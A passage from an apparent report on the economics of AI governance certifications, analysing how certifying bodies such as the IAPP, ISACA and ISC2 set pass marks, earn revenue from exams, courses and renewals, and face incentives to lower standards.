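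DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, also found that a monopolist can gain from strictness, even without retake fees. To maximise revenue, the monopolist sets a higher standard than sellers would choose for themselves and tests fewer of them. Sellers in this model do not know the quality of what they are selling before the test, and testing costs money. AI governance candidates probably have a rough idea of their own ability, so their situation falls somewhere between this model and Lizzeri's.

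A certifying body earns more from retakes when more candidates fail, whatever the cause. Ambiguous questions would lower the pass rate as effectively as demanding ones, so a low pass rate doesn't prove that an exam is valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure.

### Tests that tell candidates something new

A candidate who has memorised the AI Act usually knows this before the exam, but may not know whether they would spot a gap in a model's test data. Celik and Strausz separate the information a seller already has from new information that only a test can produce. They find that a monopoly certifier reveals all of the existing information but withholds some or all of the new information, even if testing costs nothing.

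They explain this through pricing. The certifier offers a menu of certificates, and sellers who think more highly of their goods choose the more expensive ones, so buyers can infer what sellers believe without any testing. A test of true quality helps confident sellers most, since they are more likely to get a good result. If the certifier sold an informative test cheaply to doubtful sellers, confident ones would buy it too, and the certifier would have to cut the price of the expensive certificate to keep them buying it.

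In the paper's main numerical example, the market could produce a value of 1/2 if everyone knew true quality. Without any information it produces 1/4. When sellers reveal their beliefs through the certificates they choose, it produces 1/3, all of which the certifier keeps. The most profitable menu of certificates produces no more than this and includes no real test. Other versions of the model include some testing, so the gap between 1/3 and 1/2 is not a general estimate.

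The model may explain why certifying bodies might prefer knowledge exams to practical ones, even where marking a practical exam would be cheap. Marking practical exams is usually expensive, though, so cost alone could produce the same preference, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two motives apart. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should concentrate on getting certifiers to produce new information.

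### Reputation, and how long employers take to notice

The pass-mark example assumes that employers know the standard. If they don't, a certifying body can lower it and sell more credentials while employers keep paying holders the same. The risk of losing employers' trust restrains the certifying body.

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, worked out when that restraint is strong enough. A new seller arrives in each period with a product whose quality lies between 0 and 1. The certifier can inspect it honestly for a fee or take a bribe and award the top grade. Buyers discover the true quality after using the product, and once they catch a false certificate they never trust the certifier again. Honesty lasts only if the certifier values the future enough. The certifier's discount factor, the value today of one unit of money in the next period, must be at least

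λ(1 − f) / [λ(1 − f) + (1 − 2f)(f − c)]

where f is the fee, c is the cost of an inspection, and λ is how much of each unit of bribe the certifier can actually use. With free inspections and bribes at full value, the most profitable honest fee is 0.25, and the discount factor has to be at least 0.86. If the fee drops to 0.1, it has to be at least 0.92, because a certifier who earns little from honest work has little to lose. Strausz shows that honesty can even require a fee above the one a monopolist would normally choose. Low exam fees are good for candidates, but by this argument they weaken the certifying body's reason to protect its name.

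No candidate has to bribe anyone for a similar temptation to arise with exams. An easier pass mark brings in fees from people who would otherwise have failed or stayed away. Suppose this adds g to the certifying body's income each year for k years, until employers notice, after which it loses L every year. With a yearly discount factor of d, the gain is worth g(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) today and the loss is worth L·d^k/(1 − d). Lowering the standard pays if

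g/L > d^k / (1 − d^k)

At d = 0.9 and k = 1, the yearly gain must be more than 9 times the yearly loss for the certifying body to benefit from lowering its standard. This threshold falls to about 1.44 at k = 5 and about 0.54 at k = 10, where the body gains overall even if it loses nearly twice as much in each year of lost trust as it gained in each year of laxity. Impatience also lowers the threshold. If d is 0.8, perhaps because the managers expect to leave soon, the threshold at k = 5 is about 0.49.

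In Strausz's model, buyers find out at once (k = 1), but employers in a young profession are likely to take much longer. Spence described hiring as an investment under uncertainty, because an employer learns what someone can do only some time after hiring them. In AI governance, employers learn little even then, since careless reviewers can easily have clean records.

A single employer also often hires too few holders to notice that the standard has dropped. Suppose a lower pass mark cuts the share of competent holders from four in five to three in five. An employer that hires five holders over several years, and judges each of them correctly, will find three or fewer competent people about 66% of the time under the lower standard, but also about 26% of the time under the old one. An audit firm that hires a hundred holders would see roughly sixty competent people instead of eighty, and would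 notice quickly. So k depends partly on whether large employers hire enough holders to detect a change and have enough expertise to judge them.

Changes in the subject also make a lowered standard harder to detect. After a reorganisation like the one the IAPP made to the AIGP, an employer who finds later holders weaker on some topic cannot easily tell whether the pass mark fell or the syllabus changed. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economic literature, Dranove and Jin (2010) note that people can take a long time to distinguish honest error from manipulation. They describe a model in which certifiers first build a reputation with accurate information and then take advantage of it. They also report that certifiers are more likely to inflate ratings when more buyers take those ratings at face value, as an employer with no expert of its own probably would.

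Growth has the opposite effect. A certifying body in a young field expects most of its sales to come later, so it has more to lose. If both g and L grow by 5% a year, the effective discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.945, and the threshold at five years rises from 1.44 to about 3.1. A certifying body therefore has good reason to protect its exam if it expects AI governance to become a large profession, and much less if it expects the current interest to fade.

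The argument so far assumes that a reputation for laxity drives customers away, but the candidates are the ones who pay. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, show that a certifier's profit can rise with its reputation for accuracy up to a point and then fall, because greater accuracy attracts good sellers but sometimes repels poor ones. Dranove and Jin mention car emissions inspectors, who can win business with a reputation for easy passes. The comparison fits best where an employer merely wants staff with a certificate on file, because job applicants otherwise need a certificate that impresses the employer, while car owners need only a pass.

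### Competing certifying bodies

Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. In the pass-mark example, suppose the first certifying body has a pass mark of 1 and charges 50, and a rival offers an exam with a pass mark of 60 for 40. Anyone who can pass the harder exam would earn 80 and keep 40 after the fee, compared with 0.5 under the first credential. They all switch, and the average ability of the first body's remaining holders drops to about 30. A third exam could then attract the rival's best holders in the same way.

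A certifying body can attract candidates with a harder exam only if employers know that the exam is harder. If employers treat every "certified AI auditor" alike, holders of the easier and harder credentials earn the same, and someone who could pass either exam has no reason to choose the harder one. The certifying bodies then compete on price and ease. AI governance has several issuers and no agreement on what their titles mean, so competition probably does less to raise standards there than among credentials that employers know well.

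Candidates can also shop around. Suppose three rival exams are equally fair, and a weak candidate has an independent one-in-three chance of passing each. Their chance of passing at least one is 19 in 27, or about 70%, and they will leave the failures off their CV. According to Dranove and Jin, *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) makes a related point, that having several certifiers encourages shopping around, especially when outsiders cannot see who applied. Employers can therefore get a misleading picture of a candidate even when every exam is fair.

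In Bouvard and Levy's published version (2017), a second certifier improves behaviour when each seller uses only one of them, but when sellers hold several certificates, competition may widen the range in which a certifier's concern for its reputation makes its information worse. Security and audit staff often hold more than one credential, and ISACA's AI exams require it. However, the model's certificates are close substitutes, whereas an older security credential and an AI one are not.

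Strausz expects price competition to end with a single certifier. A certifier with a third of the market has only a third of the future business to lose, but each bribe is worth just as much, so it needs a higher fee to stay honest than one serving the whole market. Buyers who understand this will trust only the large certifier. On this view, one dominant AI governance credential could be more reliable than six small ones. But the monopoly certifier in Lizzeri's model is honest and still reveals almost nothing. Strausz assumes that a truthful certifier reports exact quality, so his argument shows that a large certifier may keep to its stated standard, but not that the standard will be demanding.

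### Changing who pays, or how

The candidate-pays model, in which the people being examined fund the examiner, seems the most likely to encourage lower standards. Stahl and Strausz (2017) defend it for markets where sellers know their own quality and have no other good way to show it. When sellers pay, buyers can infer something from a seller's failure to apply, since a good seller probably would have, but when buyers pay, they can infer nothing from a product being untested. A certifier paid by buyers also has a reason to keep the market opaque, because buyers in a transparent market wouldn't need it. An AI governance examiner paid by employers would have the same reason not to publish its results. In several other markets, researchers have measured whether payment by the examined party distorts results.

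After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators blamed credit rating agencies' fees, which rose with the rating, and some proposed flat fees payable in advance. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that such a rule need not reduce a certifier's profit, because the certifier can change what it discloses. With a flat fee, it must make weak and strong sellers equally willing to pay, so it groups some of them together and buyers learn less. Exam fees are already flat if candidates pay the same whether they pass or fail. That removes the most direct motive for passing someone, but it does not ensure that passing means much. The paper's model leaves out dishonest certifiers, so its argument does not undermine the case for flat fees as a protection against inflated results.

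Selling courses alongside an exam raises a similar problem. Strausz argued that the US rule separating audit from consulting work, introduced after the Enron scandal, might make auditors easier to corrupt because it reduced what they would lose if caught. A rule against selling both courses and exams could have the same effect, but only if it cut the income at risk (L) by more than it cut the gain from an easy exam (g). If an easy exam helps to sell courses, then selling courses raises g as well as L.

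### What non-profit status changes

Most of the certifiers in these models are for-profit, whereas the IAPP and ISC2 are non-profits. A non-profit has no owners to pay, but it must still fund salaries, offices and programmes. In the pass-mark example, a non-profit that wanted the strictest exam that would cover costs of 2,000 could set the pass mark at 60. If its costs grew to 3,500, it would have to lower the pass mark to 30, even if no one there was greedy.

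Non-profits might also choose uninformative results for good reasons. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while a mandatory label for large appliances gives exact figures. People who expect a mediocre score may avoid a voluntary exam that publishes scores, and employers then learn nothing about them. A certifying body that cares only about informing employers could therefore prefer to report only pass or fail. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) adds that less precise results can sometimes protect a certifier from bribery. An employer should not read much into the lack of a published score.

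Members can also affect a non-profit's standards. Those who already hold the credential gain if it stays rare, as in Leland's argument, and in an association they may vote or sit on committees. Staff are responsible for the budget and usually gain from growth. How strict the exam can be depends on which group has more say and how much of the budget exam fees have to cover.

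## How certifying bodies earn their money

Few certifying bodies rely only on exam fees. The IAPP, ISACA and ISC2 also sell courses, conferences and memberships, often to people who hold or want one of their credentials. The pass mark therefore affects several kinds of income, because some grow when more people pass and others depend on candidates needing help to pass.

### One candidate's payments

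Ben, an invented example, handles privacy compliance at a bank that has just asked him to take on AI governance, and he wants the AIGP. The table's exam and retake prices are the member prices in the IAPP's 2024 handbook. The other prices are invented round numbers.

| What Ben buys over two years | Price | Where the IAPP counts the income |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of membership | $600 (invented) | Membership dues |
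| Preparation course | $1,200 (invented) | Training and certification |
| First exam attempt, which he fails | $649 | Training and certification |
| Retake, which he passes | $475 | Training and certification |
| One conference | $1,500 (invented) | Events |
| Total | $4,424 | |

The two exam attempts make up about a quarter of the total. Ben could have bought much less, because the AIGP requires neither a course nor membership. A non-member who studied alone and passed on the first attempt would have paid $799, and the IAPP would have waived the first two-year maintenance fee. That candidate would have brought in less than a fifth of what Ben did.

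Ben pays for the course and the first attempt before anyone knows whether he will pass. If he failed and gave up, the IAPP would probably lose the retake fee, the conference fee and the second year's dues, which total $2,275, or just over half of what he would otherwise pay. So although the IAPP earns $475 if Ben fails once and tries again, it has a stronger reason to want him to pass eventually.

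### The IAPP's accounts

The IAPP's 2022 tax return, which ProPublica republished as *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, breaks down its $58.3 million in revenue by activity. None of that revenue came from an AI credential, because the AIGP did not go on sale until 2024.

| Source of income, 2022 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Training and certification | $18.9 million | 32% |
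| Events | $18.7 million | 32% |
| Membership dues | $12.9 million | 22% |
| Government grants | $3.4 million | 6% |
| Advertising and publications | $3.1 million | 5% |
| Investments and other income | $1.3 million | 2% |

The IAPP paid $1.35 million that year to Pearson, which runs its exams at test centres and under remote supervision. It reported $2.66 million of "certification expenses", which may include the Pearson payment. These costs came to 14% of its income from training and certification if the payment is included, or 21% if it is separate.

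That does not mean the IAPP kept the other 80% or so as profit. It spent $32.1 million on staff, about 60% of its total spending, and its tax return does not divide that sum between exams, conferences and other activities. US tax rules require charities to split their spending by function, but the IAPP is a business league, a different kind of non-profit, and only has to report the totals.

The return also combines courses and exams in one line, so nobody outside the IAPP can work out a margin for either. Pearson took about 22% of exam income if exams brought in $6 million of the $18.9 million, but less than 10% if they brought in $14 million. The split matters for the theory in the previous section because a body that earns mainly from exam attempts gains more from retakes, while one that earns mainly from courses gains more from an exam that people feel they need a course to pass.

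ProPublica lists the association's 2024 revenue, in the AIGP's first year, as $71.3 million, with expenses of $60.1 million and net assets of $94.7 million. Its summary of that year's return gives only a combined figure for programme income, $63.7 million. If training and certification had kept its 2022 share of that income, it would have earned about $22.5 million, but the new credential may well have changed the share. Programme income grew by 7.5% in 2024, down from 10.7% in 2023, so the AIGP's launch did not visibly speed up the association's growth.

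In 2023, before the AIGP, the IAPP paid Pearson $1.32 million, slightly less than the year before, according to Intellispect's compilation of tax data, *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*. If those payments roughly follow the number of exams taken, the IAPP's extra income that year came mostly from higher prices or other products.

In 2021 the IAPP's second-highest earner was an enterprise sales executive, someone who sells to organisations. The executive earned $429,354, more than the chief operating officer. An employer that pays for a whole team's courses and exams may care less than Ben would about whether everyone needs the course.

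### ISC2 and ISACA

ISC2's *2025 Annual Report* contains audited accounts that separate exams from education, which makes ISC2 the easiest of the three to analyse.

| ISC2 | Income, 2024 | Income, 2025 | Direct costs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | $38.6 million | $35.5 million | $17.8 million |
| Renewal fees | $28.7 million | $33.2 million | Not separated |
| Education and events | $26.3 million | $25.5 million | $10.6 million |

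The exam costs include $4.2 million for the question pool, as ISC2 spreads the cost of each question over three years. After the costs it reports separately for exams and education, but before staff and other shared costs, ISC2 kept 50% of its exam income and 58% of its education income.

ISC2's income from renewals grew by 16% in 2025, while its exam income fell by 8%. Another year like that would make renewals its largest source of income. Renewals brought in about $122 for each of its 270,764 members and associates. In the previous section's retake example, the easy exam became the more profitable one once each holder brought in more than $400 in renewals, which would take a little over three years at ISC2's average. But ISC2 also has a reason to protect the credential, because holders can stop paying as soon as employers stop caring about it.

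ISACA is the largest of the three, with revenue of $117.1 million in 2024, expenses of $106.3 million and net assets of $113.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Information Systems Audit And Control Association Inc*. Its programme income of $99.8 million is listed there as a single figure that does not separate dues, exams and training.

ISACA also has a smaller but high-margin income from selling goods. The tax data in Civic Intelligence's *Information Systems Audit And* show that it sold $9.1 million of goods from inventory that cost it $0.4 million. The goods are presumably books and study guides, and the inventory cost leaves out the work of writing them, so the true margin is lower. Still, once sales of a study guide have covered the cost of writing it, each further copy is almost pure profit until the exam changes.

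ISACA paid PSI, its testing contractor, $2.6 million in 2024. It paid Google $2.3 million for search and advertising, and spent $7.3 million on advertising in total. The comparison shows how much ISACA has to spend to find buyers, but it is a poor measure of exam quality because staff and volunteers do most of the work on the exams. Advertising to candidates may be the main way to sell a young credential that few employers request.

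Associations can also stop selling a credential. ISACA lists three retired ones, including Certified in Emerging Technology. ISACA has dozens of other products to sell, but someone who spent months earning a retired credential has to explain it to employers. People who buy a new AI credential take the same risk.

### Owners, members and the sale of CompTIA

PECB and TRECCERT may set high standards, but they are companies whose owners can take out the profits. They don't file the kind of public tax return that US non-profits do, so an employer cannot compare their income from courses with their income from exams.

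CompTIA's certification business, which issues the widely held Security+ credential, has moved from a non-profit trade association to private equity ownership. In November 2024 two private equity firms, H.I.G. Capital and Thoma Bravo, agreed to buy the CompTIA brand, exams and training products, and they completed the purchase early in 2025. The trade association continued as a separate non-profit, renamed the Global Technology Industry Association.

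Holders' certifications remained valid, and they still renew them under the CompTIA name, but their renewal fees now go to a business that investors own. As a private company, it no longer has to publish what it earns from exams or what it pays its executives.

Private equity firms usually plan to resell a company within several years. As the previous section explained, owners who expect to leave soon gain more from lowering a standard. They also have a reason to maintain it, because the next buyer is paying for future income, which depends on employers' trust. But this protects the exam only if the buyer can detect a decline before employers do. Non-profit managers who expect to change jobs face a similar temptation, and the sale of CompTIA is not evidence that its exams have become easier.

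Non-profit associations differ widely in how much power they give their members. ISACA's members vote on any sale of all or substantially all of its assets, according to Civic Intelligence. ISC2's members elect its board, which is made up entirely of ISC2 credential holders and sets the requirements for earning a credential. Existing holders therefore control entry, an arrangement that Leland expected to make standards too high. The IAPP has more than 90,000 members, but it reported on its 2022 tax return that they could not elect its board. IAPP holders who want a stricter exam have to persuade the board or stop renewing their credentials.

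### Selling the course as well as the exam

ISACA sold AI courses before it had an AI exam. It released eight courses in 2024, according to its summary of that year, and began selling its first AI exam in May 2025. Other companies also prepare candidates for ISACA's exams. On its website, ISACA tells potential training partners that candidates took over 24,000 exams through its enterprise training in 2025, and invites these companies to "capitalize on this high demand".

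Suppose a candidate will take an exam only once and values the credential at $5,000. A course that raises the chance of passing from 50% to 80% is worth up to $1,500 to this candidate, even if it teaches nothing useful for work. A course that raises the chance from 50% to 55% is worth up to $250. A certifying body that also teaches can affect how much a course helps because it decides what is on the exam, while a company that only teaches has to accept the exam as it is.

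A certifying body that sells courses would earn more from them if its exam tested knowledge rather than practical skill. A course would help candidates pass an exam on the text of the EU AI Act, since a teacher can cover the relevant articles in a few days. It would help much less with an exam that gave candidates forty pages of documentation and left them to notice which customers were missing from the test data, because people learn to do that over months of practice. Course sales therefore strengthen the preference for knowledge exams that Celik and Strausz's model predicts for other reasons.

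Candidates judge a preparation course largely by whether they pass, so course writers have good reason to teach only what the exam covers. This is harmless if the exam covers the job well. A pilot who trains hard for a realistic emergency drill learns to handle emergencies. But the AIGP does not require anyone to run a bias test, and Ben, who has a job and an exam date, is unlikely to choose a longer course that teaches him how.

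Selling courses also gives certifying bodies a reason to keep the syllabus the same. A major change makes slides, textbooks and practice exams out of date, including those that training partners may have paid to use. AI governance changes quickly, so course sellers often face the cost of replacing these materials.

The IAPP reorganised the AIGP's syllabus within a year of launch, so wanting to keep selling the same course did not prevent the change. A certifying body can also earn money from changes by selling existing holders a course on what is new. Course sales are more likely to discourage changes that make an exam harder to coach, such as adding a practical task, because these reduce the value of every future course as well as the current one.

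Governments sometimes accept having one organisation both train and certify people. In January 2026 ISACA announced that it would manage training and certification for the assessors and instructors in CMMC, the US Department of War's cybersecurity programme for contractors. A single organisation can keep the two consistent, and in a new field few others may be able to do either.

### The IAPP's separation of exam and course writers

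The IAPP responds to worries about the course by having different experts write the course and the exam. Clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 17024 sets rules on how a certifying body may combine training with certification.

If the same person wrote a certification exam and the course that prepares candidates for it, the course would probably come to focus on the exam questions, even if the writer meant to be fair. Candidates who paid for the course would then have an advantage unrelated to their competence. Having different people write the exam and the course reduces this risk and also protects the questions, since fewer people know them.

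Separating the people who write the course from those who write the exam has much less effect on the choice of what to test. Both groups work from the same published outline, the body of knowledge, and the IAPP says that it made every effort to create "symmetry" between the training and the exam. That is reasonable, because a course that ignored the outline would not prepare its buyers for the exam. But if the outline leaves out practical skills, the course and the exam will too, however strictly the IAPP separates their writers. The IAPP developed the outline with an advisory board of outside experts, who have less reason than its staff to care about course sales. But its own managers still decide whether to pay for a different format, and the IAPP reports course and exam income on the same line of its accounts.

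The separation also covers only the IAPP's own course. AIGP holders can earn continuing education credits by writing exam questions and teaching AI courses, and some teach for other providers. For complete protection, the IAPP would need to keep question writers out of those courses too, for example through confidentiality agreements.

Pass rates could help test whether the separation works. If people who took the IAPP's course passed the exam much more often than people with similar experience who took a rival's course of the same length, the IAPP's course would be either better taught or closer to the exam questions. A practical task unrelated to the exam could help show which, since better teaching should improve results on that task too.

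### Whether other income pays for a better exam

Associations can reasonably reply that income from courses and conferences pays for exams that candidates' fees alone could not support. This income could also raise standards. In the previous section's example, the non-profit certifying body had costs of 3,500 and had to set its pass mark at 30 to break even. If conferences contributed 1,500, the exam would have to earn only 2,000, and the pass mark could rise to 60.

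The case for funding a credential from other income is strongest when the credential is new. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maintaining an exam costs $1 million a year regardless of how many people take it, and that each candidate brings in $500 after the testing company's charge. The exam needs 2,000 candidates a year to cover its costs, and with 800 it loses $600,000. A certifying body with no other income would have to close the exam, raise the price or make it cheaper to run. An association with profitable conferences can cover the loss while the credential grows, and can study the results as they come in.

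ISC2's accounts partly support this reading, depending on how one divides the costs. In 2025 its exams earned $17.7 million more than their direct costs, which suggests that they don't need a subsidy. But ISC2 also spent $76.6 million on everything other than the direct costs of exams and education, including staff, software and professional fees. Exams cover their own costs only if their share of that sum is less than about 23%. If their share is 38%, the same as their share of income from exams, education and renewals, they lose about $11 million, which other income covers.

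ISC2 spent $3.1 million on developing exam questions in 2025, and volunteers contributed work it valued at another $2.0 million. Together these equal about 14% of its exam income. ISC2 says renewal fees also help pay for exam development, security and accreditation. Volunteers benefit when the credential is respected, and many already do the job the exam covers. They might be less willing to write questions for free if the profits went to investors, which gives non-profit status a practical advantage.

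The argument for subsidy has two weaknesses. First, conference and membership income can depend on how many people hold the credential, because holders need continuing education credits and may join to avoid maintenance fees. Where it does, a certifying body that relies on it still gains from passing more people. Second, advertising and government grants, which depend less on the pass mark, brought in only 11% of the IAPP's revenue in 2022.

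The other weakness is that associations may save the extra income or spend it on something else. At the end of 2024, the IAPP's net assets equalled about 19 months of its spending. Its surplus that year was $11.2 million, of which $7.3 million came from investments and sales of assets and $3.9 million from everything else. If the AIGP included a practical task that cost $300 per candidate to mark, and 5,000 people took the exam each year, marking would cost $1.5 million a year. The $300 and the 5,000 are guesses, but marking would have to cost more than twice as much to use up the $3.9 million.

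## Membership, renewal fees and continuing education credits

The IAPP and ISACA keep earning money from people after they pass an exam. Both charge dues-paying members less for exams and cut or waive their renewal fees. Credential holders must also log continuing education credits, which are hours of approved learning, and can earn them at the association's own events.

### What the AIGP and the AAIA cost to keep

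The AIGP certification lasts two years, and each renewal requires 20 continuing education credits and a $250 maintenance fee. For non-members, the exam price includes the first term's fee. Members never pay the fee, but their dues are $295 a year, according to the IAPP's study guide. The IAPP's *AIGP Exam* lists the same exam prices as the 2024 handbook.

ISACA's audit credential, the AAIA, has a three-year cycle with an annual fee. The exam costs $459 for members (ISACA's 2025 candidate guide) and $599 for non-members (*What Is AAIA*, by the training vendor Training Camp). The application costs $50. After that, members pay $20 a year and non-members $35 (ISACA, *How do I maintain my AAIA?*). ISACA charges $145 to join and $135 a year afterwards, and most members must also pay local chapter dues.

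The table covers two full cycles of each credential: four years for the AIGP and six for the AAIA. It assumes the candidate passes on the first attempt and an AAIA holder pays the annual fee six times.

| | AIGP, non-member | AIGP, member | AAIA, non-member | AAIA, member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam and application | $799 | $649 | $649 | $509 |
| Maintenance fees | $250 | Covered by dues | $210 | $120 |
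| Membership dues | None | $1,180 | None | $820, plus chapter dues |
| Total | $1,049 | $1,829 | $859 | $1,449, plus chapter dues |

On fees alone, joining costs more than not joining for both credentials, by $780 for the AIGP and at least $590 for the AAIA. IAPP's *Stay certified* invites holders to "say goodbye to maintenance fees" by buying a membership, which costs $590 over two years and replaces a fee of $250. Training Camp's *AIGP Certification Cost, Salary, and Who Should Get It* advises that joining before the exam makes financial sense for people who plan to stay in the field, but this is true only if they also buy other things.

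Ben, the bank employee from the previous section, did buy other things. At official prices, membership saves him $150 on the first exam attempt, $150 on the retake, $200 on the preparation course and $150 on a conference. These savings total $650 and his dues are $590, so he comes out $60 ahead in his first term. In his second term he has no exam to take, and membership costs him $340 more than the maintenance fee. He would have to attend three conferences in two years to earn that back. The IAPP wrote in an older article, *Ever Wondered What Value You're Getting for Your Membership*, that the savings on one event would roughly cover the average dues. In 2026 they cover about half of a year's dues.

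Membership is cheaper than the maintenance fee only for people who pay $125 a year or less. Students pay $50, and IAPP's *Group Membership* offers government agencies and non-profits ten memberships for $1,000, or $100 each. A civil servant in such a group would save money by joining, even without using any other member benefits.

For the AAIA, the credits matter more than the fees. Holders need at least 10 credits a year in AI. In a June 2026 newsletter, the ISACA Germany Chapter (2026) advertised more than 72 free credits for members, including 50 webinars that ISACA values at $3,750, or about $75 each. Membership adds roughly $98 a year to the bill, so someone who would otherwise buy two of these webinars a year for $150 saves money by joining, unless chapter dues are more than about $52. A non-member who finds free webinars elsewhere doesn't have this reason to join.

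An AAIA holder must also keep the older credential that qualified them for the exam and pay any fees its issuer charges. ISACA's fees for a second AI credential are unclear. Its AAIA page lists a single annual fee of $20 or $35 for all of its "Advanced" credentials, but ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIR?* lists a fee of $45 or $85 for the AI risk credential.

### What counts as a credit

Holders don't have to buy their credits from the association. In its continuing education policy, the IAPP (2025) accepts outside events and web conferences at one credit an hour, without a limit, so a non-member can renew the AIGP by paying $250 and watching 20 hours of free webinars from other organisations. The main advantage of the IAPP's own events is convenience. One IAPP conference gives 12 credits and a training class 13, and the IAPP adds both to the holder's account. People who learn elsewhere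 must report each activity themselves and keep the paperwork, because the IAPP audits a random sample of outside activities every month.

The policy's weakness is that it measures attendance. The IAPP doesn't ask holders to show what they learned from a webinar or conference, and it lets them renew without retaking the exam as long as they keep logging credits. They may retest instead, though few people would choose an exam over 20 hours of continuing education.

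Credits are also only loosely tied to AI. The IAPP wants AIGP credits to match the AIGP syllabus, but its conference guidance says it will apply the 12 credits to every credential a person holds. A privacy lawyer could apparently spend two days in privacy sessions and earn more than half the credits the AIGP requires.

The IAPP's first AIGP handbook (2024) also rewarded practical work, giving holders up to seven credits a term for activities such as auditing an AI system, testing a model or taking part in a red-teaming exercise. The 2025 list of eligible activities leaves this work out. The IAPP may have found such claims hard to check, since a certificate of attendance is easier to audit than a company's internal red-teaming exercise. But of everything on the old list, practical work was closest to the skills that the AIGP's multiple-choice exam cannot test.

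Other certifying bodies link renewal to membership in different ways. The IIA, the internal auditors' association, includes renewal fees in its North American memberships. OCEG, which certifies people in governance, risk and compliance, renews a certificate only if the holder has an active paid pass, according to its *Continuing Professional Education (CPE) Policy*. ISO/IEC 17024 does not allow a certifying body to make membership a condition of certification, so the $250 fee matters to the IAPP even if few people choose it.

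### Why associations sell these things together

Bundling, or selling several products as a package, can earn more than selling each one separately. Suppose one holder values two more years of the credential at $200 and the other benefits of membership at $400, while a second holder values the credential at $400 and the other benefits at $50. If the association sells the two products separately, it can earn at most $800, for instance by charging $200 for renewal, which both would buy, and $400 for the benefits, which only the first would buy. If it instead charges $400 for renewal alone and $600 for renewal and membership together, the first holder buys the package, the second buys renewal alone, and the association earns $1,000. The association doesn't need to know which holder is which, because each chooses the option that suits them.

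This is a form of price discrimination, or charging people different prices according to what they are willing to pay. The example also shows a benefit, since the first holder would have let the credential lapse if renewal had cost $400 without the package.

The price of the IAPP's exams varies widely by buyer. At a 2026 conference, the IAPP sold members AIGP training for $1,545, or $1,645 with the exam. The exam therefore cost $100 for people who bought the course, but $450 for people who came only for the exam. Members paid $649 for it online. This makes a course more attractive to someone who was thinking of studying alone. Students get the steepest discount. According to Santa Clara Law's *IAPP Student Membership*, the law school's students can buy online training, a textbook, an exam and a year's membership for $323. A student who fails pays $375 for a retake, which is more than the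 whole package costs.

Low prices for newcomers make sense for a seller whose customers lose a lot by leaving. The IAPP suspends AIGP holders who stop paying and, if they are still suspended when their term ends, revokes the credential, so they have to pass the exam again. If that takes $799 and 30 hours of study, and a holder values an hour at $50, regaining the credential costs about $2,300. For a holder who already attends enough events to earn the credits, paying $250 to stay certified is worthwhile if they see more than an 11% chance of needing the credential again. If they would have to find 20 extra hours for the credits, the chance has to be above 54%.

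If a credential holder's membership lapses during a certification term, the IAPP suspends the credential immediately. A candidate who joins for a year to get the cheaper exam therefore has to continue paying after that year to keep the credential active.

### Earning from people who have already passed

Renewal income starts small but can eventually exceed exam income. Suppose a certifying body examines 10,000 people a year at $600 each, 7,000 of them pass, and each holder pays $150 a year starting the year after passing. If 10% of holders drop out every year, renewals bring in about $0.9 million in the second year and $3.2 million in the fifth. In the eleventh year they overtake exam income, which stays at $6 million a year. ISC2 seems to be near that point, since its renewal income came close to its exam income in 2025.

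A certifying body with renewal income can better afford to turn candidates away. If the number of candidates halved in the twelfth year, its income from exams and renewals would fall by about a quarter, while a body that relied on exam fees alone would lose half.

Raising the pass mark also costs the body little at first. If 500 fewer people pass each year, the body loses $67,500 in renewals the following year, but the loss eventually grows to $675,000 a year. Existing holders would probably welcome the change, because it makes their credential rarer and doesn't apply to them. Lowering the pass mark increases renewal income, but most of the increase arrives years later, so managers who expect to leave soon gain less from it than they would from a rush of new exam fees.

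Renewals also give the body more to lose if employers stop trusting the credential. Losing half its business in the eleventh year would cost it about $3 million a year without renewals and about $6 million with them. By the earlier formula for when laxity pays, the gain from an easier exam would have to be about twice as large to be worth the risk. This protection is weaker when holders who let the credential lapse would have to retake the exam, because they may keep paying for several years after employers have lost interest, and managers would be slow to see the loss in revenue.

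Renewal income discourages strictness most when it comes to retesting existing holders. Suppose the same body made holders pass an exam every three years, charged $150 for it and spent $75 on supervision. It would gain $25 a year from each person who stayed and lose $150 a year from each one who failed or left, so it would lose money if more than about one in seven failed or left. Few AI governance jobs require a credential, so people who dislike the retest can easily leave, and the most experienced holders may have the least reason to stay.

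Withdrawing a credential for bad work should be less of a financial problem. On these numbers, one holder's future renewals are worth about $1,350, which is small next to the harm a notorious holder could do to the credential's reputation. Investigating complaints costs much more than the lost fees. The IAPP's continuing education policy allows it to revoke a credential for unpaid fees, missing credits or false claims about credits, none of which concerns the quality of the holder's work. ISACA also requires holders to follow a code of ethics.

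### What happened when doctors had to renew

The closest well-studied case is maintenance of certification for American doctors. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), one of 24 boards in a national network, certifies specialists in internal medicine. Certificates it issued before 1990 last for life, but Law Street Media reported that it has issued only time-limited ones since then. No state requires doctors to hold a board certification, but many hospitals and insurers want one, so a doctor has far more to lose by giving up certification than an AIGP holder does.

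*Fees for Certification and Finances of Medical Specialty Boards* (Drolet and Tandon, 2017) examines the tax returns of the 24 boards. In 2013 the boards took in $263 million and spent $239 million. Exam fees made up 88% of revenue, while exams accounted for 21% of spending and pay and benefits for 54%. Between 2003 and 2013 the boards' combined net assets grew from $237 million to $635 million, enough to cover more than two and a half years of spending. Doctors paid an average of $257 a year to maintain a certification in 2017, about twice what an AIGP non-member pays. The boards charged more than their programmes cost, but these figures don't measure whether the programmes worked.

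Two studies in a 2014 issue of the medical journal *JAMA* used the rule change to find out. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues compared 956 internists who first certified in 1991, and so had to recertify, with 974 who certified in 1989 and held lifetime certificates. They followed the internists' Medicare patients from 1999 to 2005, before and after the 1991 group's deadline. Hospital stays that good outpatient care can often prevent rose by about the same amount in both groups. Annual costs per patient grew by $167 less, or about 2.5%, for patients of the doctors who had to recertify.

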